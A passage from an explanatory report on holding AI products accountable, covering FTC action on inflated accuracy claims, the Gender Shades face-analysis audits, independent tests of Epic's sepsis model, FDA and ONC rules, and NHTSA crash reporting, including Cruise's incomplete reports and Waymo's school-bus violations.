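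Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC refused, saying that the duty to hold evidence was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a further duty to post the evidence for each claim on the company's web pages. The final order refers to a provision for such a "public statement" but does not contain that provision. Customers therefore cannot demand Workado's evidence, although the FTC can, and the email to subscribers omits the 74.5 and 53.2 per cent figures.

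### What makes an accuracy claim unlawful

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC judges a claim by how buyers would understand it, and does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Someone who pastes a blog post into Workado's tool would take "98.3% accuracy" to apply to blog posts, so a true result for research abstracts is no defence.

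The FTC can win a case without establishing a product's true error rate, because it treats unsupported claims as a separate fault from false ones. It charged Workado with making a claim that was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time". How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that cites tests must have them. Under this approach, a seller that advertises 1 severe error in 100,000 has to produce a count large enough to support that rate. The authority can ask for the count instead of reviewing 300,000 patient records itself.

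Texas law is stricter in one respect. The Texas Attorney General's petition against a school software company, *State v. PowerSchool Holdings, Inc., and PowerSchool Group, LLC*, cites a test under which an act is deceptive if it could deceive "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". Under that test, Pieces would probably have gained little by arguing that a careful hospital would have asked how the company calculated its rate. Texas also prohibits sellers from withholding information they know in order to induce a sale.

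Apart from that last rule, these laws mainly target what a company has claimed, so they add to developers' incentive to stay vague.

### US enforcement in 2026

The FTC still pursues false claims about AI products but has become less willing to hold toolmakers responsible for what customers might do with their tools. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes this as a return to basics, with enforcement focused on what companies claim about their own AI.

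In January 2026 the FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave. The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) presents the case as part of a continuing campaign against deceptive AI marketing. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly used AI and people's voice data. It is hard for the FTC to obtain money without a settlement. In the Cox case, DLA Piper (2026) explains, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court.

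In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that mainly targets secret ideological steering. It argues that a company may deceive customers if it secretly steers its system's answers for ideological ends, and that federal law overrides state laws that require such steering, such as Colorado's AI law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that this would make the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the constitutional protection of speech. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal treats hallucinations as a result of technical limits that do not by themselves make a company's conduct deceptive. That would not obviously protect a company that advertised a false hallucination rate, because the deception would lie in the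 advertised figure.

The largest developers may now face closer attention. *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan, cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, covering their controls on AI agents and several security incidents. California has separately sued OpenAI over its safety assurances. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the FTC's completed cases concern companies far from the frontier of AI development.

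### Gender Shades and the effect of being named

Outside researchers cannot demand a company's records, but they can choose their own test cases and publish the results. The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial software that classified people in photographs as men or women. Researchers later tested a hospital sepsis warning system in the same way and found it less accurate than advertised.

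Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well on them while often failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and classified their skin type using a dermatological scale. In 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. All three had error rates below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men and from about 21 to 35 per cent for darker-skinned women.

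Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit had not named.

| Company | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
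| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 6.6% | 22.5% |

Publicity may have caused the improvement. All three named companies released new versions soon after the audit, and the largest gains were for the group with the highest error rates in the audit. The unnamed companies still had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

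But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start, or not at all. There were only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name, so other differences between the companies could also explain the gap. Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, and some of the work behind the new versions may have begun before the audit.

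Buolamwini and Gebru had also sent the companies their results before publication, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the fault. Once the companies knew what the test looked like, they could improve on faces like those in it without improving as much on others. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent.

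The audit probably influenced what the three companies fixed and how soon, given the timing and IBM's public response, but the size of that effect is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have had to test all five products at the start, choose at random which companies to name, and then retest them all on new photographs.

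## A hospital sepsis warning system, and the rules for medical AI that changes

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want software that warns staff before a doctor would notice. Epic Systems, whose electronic patient record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released such a program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. It reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. It alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

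Epic built and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's documentation gave it an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well the model separates patients with sepsis from the rest. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic kept the model's accuracy figures on a website that only customers could open, and no regulator had reviewed the model before release.

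### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was one of those customers, so its researchers could compare the scores with what happened to the patients. In June 2021 a team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what they called the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

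To decide which stays involved sepsis, they combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a second test, which required a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. They found sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7 per cent. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. The published totals give these counts:

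| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33 per cent (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that set off no alert, was 83 per cent (29,775 of 35,903).

Positive predictive value is the chance that a patient flagged by an alert has sepsis. Here it was 843 in 6,971, or 12 per cent, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Negative predictive value is the chance that a patient with no alert does not have sepsis. It was 95 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because 93 per cent of all stays involved no sepsis. Overall accuracy would mislead even more. The model classified about 80 per cent of stays correctly, while a program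 that never issued an alert would have classified about 93 per cent correctly without detecting a single case of sepsis.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63.

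The model also gave many false alarms. It issued alerts in 18 per cent of stays. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), staff would have to examine 109 patients to find each case if they re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours. Alerts are most useful for patients whom staff would otherwise have missed. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

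### Why Epic's figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that his team and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had in effect learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when.

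A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried, such as orders for antibiotics, which were among this model's inputs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adult patients that measured how much this helped. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. That fell to 62 per cent with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

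Epic's range may therefore have been an honest report of a test that did not measure what the hospitals needed to know. Workado's buyers had a similar problem with an accuracy figure measured on research abstracts. But hospitals buy an early warning system to get the warning before their doctors begin treatment, and Epic was well placed to know that.

Epic replied that the Michigan analysis was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals have to do before they switch the model on. It argued that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have missed more. The choice of threshold also cannot explain an AUC of 0.63.

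The company also pointed out that the model, running live, would probably have identified the 183 patients. That is a benefit if staff still take alerts seriously after dozens of false alarms. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers questioned validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Other improvements in care could produce the same association, but the study did measure deaths, which the Michigan team did not.

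### Why routine monitoring had not found the gap

About three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan results, although hundreds of hospitals had the evidence in their records. One reason is that staff see false alarms but not missed cases. When the model gives no alert but a doctor diagnoses sepsis, the patient gets treatment and nobody has a reason to look up the score. To find the 1,709 missed cases, researchers had to go back through every stay, apply a definition of sepsis and compare times.

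A hospital that did monitor the model could easily have repeated Epic's mistake. Billing codes and antibiotic orders are the easiest data to collect, and a monthly report that used them to determine which patients had sepsis would have made the model look much better than it was.

The first model's results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital with poor results could reasonably have blamed its own mix of patients, and nobody was likely to see the pattern because no independent body was pooling results across hospitals.

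Performance can also decline without any change to the software, because patients, record-keeping and treatment all change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the health news site STAT, which found that the algorithm's predictive value fell significantly over time. A hospital that tests a model only at installation would miss such a decline.

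### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients' records. According to a spokesperson in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, on the advice of doctors from several healthcare organisations. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites.

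Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
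|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's claim held up this time. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were right. But the score threshold needed to catch the same share of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

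The last column in the table shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a standard blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period, so the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as missed cases lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

All four systems had tuned the model, so the results do not apply to hospitals that use it untuned. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted doctors to order tests that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how often hospitals recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

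*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the system ran without showing alerts to staff. The paper analysed the stays in two ways. The usual method takes the highest score from each stay, counting only the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one.

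The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms that come more than eight hours before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The second method checks every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward needs to know. The AUC fell to 0.62 under this method, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

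Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores over the next four hours, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model. A vendor that states only "AUC 0.86" leaves out information a hospital needs to check the claim or plan its staffing.

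A better version also helps only the hospitals that install it. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. When a 2026 review of studies criticised such tools, Epic told the health reporter Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which does little to answer the criticism for customers still using one.

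### Changes that a maker declares in advance

Tuning is a problem for any regulator that approves a product only once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale. Makers might leave known faults unfixed if they had to apply again for every significant change. But if they never had to reapply, the original review would soon be a poor guide to the product in use.

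The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three main routes to market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for those similar to a device already on sale, and De Novo classification for new kinds of lower-risk device.

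A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells an FDA-authorised sepsis alert for adults and wants to retrain it every year.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists what will change. The company writes that it may retrain the model on a hospital's recent records, using the same inputs as before. A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*), so a general promise to improve accuracy would not be enough.

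The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and the release of the update. The company might commit to using at least 20,000 past hospital stays, keeping a quarter of them for testing, and discarding any score produced after a doctor ordered antibiotics. To pass, the new version must catch at least 60 per cent of sepsis cases in the test set, and at least 20 per cent of its alerts must be right. If it misses either target, the hospital keeps the old version. If it passes, the company gives it a new version number and informs the hospital. The company then tracks both figures in live use and restores the old version if the share of correct alerts falls below 15 per cent.

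In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining might reduce false alarms, but it might also teach the model a hospital's bad habits, such as testing some groups of patients late. The company could respond by checking the results separately for each group.

Any change must match the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Offering the alert for children would therefore require a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance.

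The plan combines a statement before release with monitoring afterwards. The maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the result, and if it later releases an update that failed, the FDA can compare the test record with the plan. But the maker proposes the pass mark and runs the tests, and the FDA does not review each update before release, so a weak pass mark would let a poor update through legally. Such plans also cover only products that the FDA reviews. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, and Epic's original model reached hospitals without FDA review.

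### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls are one source of evidence on what happens to devices after the FDA authorises them. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

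Early recalls suggest that some of these faults were present at release and that testing on patients might have found them. But devices with and without clinical validation differ in other ways, so the study cannot show how many recalls such testing would have prevented. The FDA also counts corrections such as software repairs as recalls, so a recalled product may stay on the market. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have checked them closely enough to find a fault.

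The FDA's public database of adverse events, known as MAUDE, has a similar weakness. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The FDA warns that reports can be incomplete or unverified, and that nobody can calculate from them how often a device fails, because the database does not record how often people use the device.

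The reporting system works best when somebody can see that a device has failed, such as when a pump stops. A sepsis alert that never appears leaves much less to report. The patient was already ill, a doctor may have made the diagnosis an hour later, and no single case proves that the model performs worse than its maker stated. Even if 1,709 such cases occurred at one hospital, the database might contain none of them. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues reviewed adverse-event reports for AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the system was insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

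In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures they use, how they detect a decline, what should trigger a new assessment and who should respond. The Epic case raised these questions, but a request for comments does not require any maker to monitor its product.

### The rule on telling hospitals about predictive tools

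Another part of the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes, these included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known limits and training data, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

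ONC called this an AI "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Unlike the model cards that AI companies publish, it was compulsory and went only to the software's users. The requirement covered tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified software, whether or not the FDA had reviewed them.

The repeal is now final. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cutting the model card from another. It argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But the rule still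 abolishes the model card, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*, and the risk-management duty goes with it. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

ONC has a point if clinical utility means use at the bedside, since a nurse responding to an alert will not read 31 facts about the software. The people who choose the software, set its thresholds and test it on local patients are more likely to use those facts. The rule was also less than two years old, which left little time for evidence of its usefulness to appear.

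Epic had given its customers an accuracy range years before any rule required one, so the Michigan researchers could compare the model's performance with it. Hospitals can still ask for such figures when they negotiate a contract. The repeal will matter most to hospitals that buy from vendors who disclose less and have no data scientists to test the models themselves.

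## Driving automation and compulsory crash reports

A car crash is easier to report than a missed sepsis alert because it leaves damage, witnesses and often a police file. In the United States, the companies behind driving software must report serious crashes within days. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, created this duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order. NHTSA does not approve cars or their software before they go on sale, so it relies heavily on evidence from the road.

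### Who must report, and how fast

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the companies NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the driving automation system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The deadline depends on the harm and the kind of system.

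| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |
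| No contact with anyone or anything | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified complaint, a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. A company therefore can't wait to finish its own inquiry before reporting. If it later learns something materially new about one of these serious crashes, it must file an update. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report can reach $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

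The 2025 amendment relaxed rules that had required companies to report the worst crashes within one day and to update their reports at fixed intervals, even with nothing to add. NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it would keep the amended order. It rejected requests to collect near misses, which it said would burden companies, and to have the reports verified, which it said would delay them. It does compare the reports with police records, press coverage and drivers' complaints to check whether companies are leaving crashes out.

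NHTSA publishes the reports every month as downloadable spreadsheets. Companies may ask it to withhold the name of the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. NHTSA removes the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, and adds codes that link reports about the same crash or vehicle.

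### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, 2,810 of them serious enough for the five-day deadline. It also expects about 3,704 reports a year involving Level 2 systems. These are planning estimates, but the agency says the Level 2 figure is consistent with the number of reports it has received under the new rules.

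Robotaxis and similar vehicles crash more often in these figures than cars with driver assistance (Level 2), but the two groups differ in size and report under different rules. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, while the fleet that NHTSA has been investigating at Waymo, a leading robotaxi company, has about 3,000 vehicles. A scraped bumper can count as a reportable crash for a robotaxi but not for a Level 2 car.

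Comparisons between companies within one group are also unreliable. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. They also learn about crashes in different ways. Some receive data from the car almost as soon as an air bag goes off. Others may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the driving automation system was on.

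Suppose two carmakers sell Level 2 systems. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported in a year | 90 | 30 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 300 million | 60 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of reportable crashes the maker hears about | 90% | 25% |
| Crashes that really happened | 100 | 120 |
| Real crashes per million miles | 0.33 | 2.00 |

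The public spreadsheets contain only the raw crash counts in the first row, which make Maker A look three times as dangerous as Maker B. Dividing by miles driven makes Maker B look more dangerous, and also correcting for the crashes that each maker never heard about gives Maker B a crash rate six times as high as Maker A's.

Even the last row may be unfair to Maker B. If its customers use the system on city streets and Maker A's customers use it on motorways, Maker B's cars meet far more pedestrians and junctions per mile. The report form has fields for the conditions of the crash, but companies may ask NHTSA to withhold some of this information.

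Under-reporting is a practical problem too. In 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, another Level 2 system, fails to warn drivers when poor visibility impairs its cameras. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, according to CBT News.

Several commenters on the order asked NHTSA to collect more data. The agency replied that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies, and that it can demand mileage when it investigates a company. That is a fair defence for an agency looking for defects, because one strange crash can reveal a fault whatever the mileage. But a city deciding which robotaxi company to welcome still has to rely on the mileage that companies choose to publish.

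Incident counts in the FDA's device database and the AI Incident Database also lack a denominator. Miles driven are clearly a sensible denominator for cars, but a chatbot's incidents could be divided by users, conversations or hours of use, and the choice might change how the companies rank.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over (Fortune, 2024). The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries.

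Cruise briefed officials the next day, including staff from the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. It played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Connection problems kept regulators from seeing that part properly, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud. Some regulators heard only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

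Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. It omitted the dragging from that first report and from a second one ten days after the crash. IoT World Today quotes an inquiry's finding that Cruise's leaders were meanwhile "fixated" on correcting press accounts that blamed the accident on their car rather than the Nissan, which had hit the woman first.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met with the DMV. By the time Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, the public already knew about it.

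| When | Who acted | What followed for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Loss of its permits to run cars without a driver |
| Late 2023 | Cruise and GM | Departure of its leaders and of about a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | A $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | A $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | A $500,000 fine and an admission that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

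Cruise had offered the California commission $75,000 in a case that could have brought a fine of up to $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove, which the general order does not require of any company. The Justice Department deferred prosecution in return for Cruise's admission and cooperation.

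The three fines totalled about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise addressed the driving fault itself by recalling 950 cars in November 2023 and changing their software. The permits mattered far more than the fines, because Cruise could not run its robotaxi business without them. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

It is less clear whether Cruise set out to deceive anyone in the briefings. The company hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's account of the findings, the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators in the meetings on 3 October. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us-versus-them" attitude to officials. But the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients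 included both Cruise and GM, and that it described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe GM's.

Cruise's later admission was about the written report, so it does not directly contradict the law firm's findings about the meetings. Although a bad video connection might excuse a failed briefing, it cannot explain why the company left the dragging out of the report.

### Waymo and the school buses

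US drivers in both directions generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the public form for a recall. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses. A release dated 20 August did not change that feature, but it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off.

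Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and says its own monitoring found it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses to catch human drivers, and by late November it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars.

Waymo began sending a fix to its cars on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It also told the Austin district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied that five of the 19 violations it had counted happened after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

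The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request. It believed its cars now behaved better around buses than human drivers do (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

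The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus "with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These preliminary findings suggest that the November correction could not have prevented this case, because the assistant made the mistake.

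The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by 20 January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026). If any of those nine happened before the August software release, Waymo's explanation does not cover them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, which St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) also reports.

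Both statements could be true of a correction that mostly worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and NHTSA's first investigation ran for almost a year after it. If there had been 20 violations in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three quarters. The public can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's notice marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the notice. Waymo's own figure also has limits, because schools close for the summer and a violation does not always lead to a citation.

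### Tesla's names and its stated intended use

Tesla told NHTSA that Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise constantly. But from May 2021 it used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing on its website, where it described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

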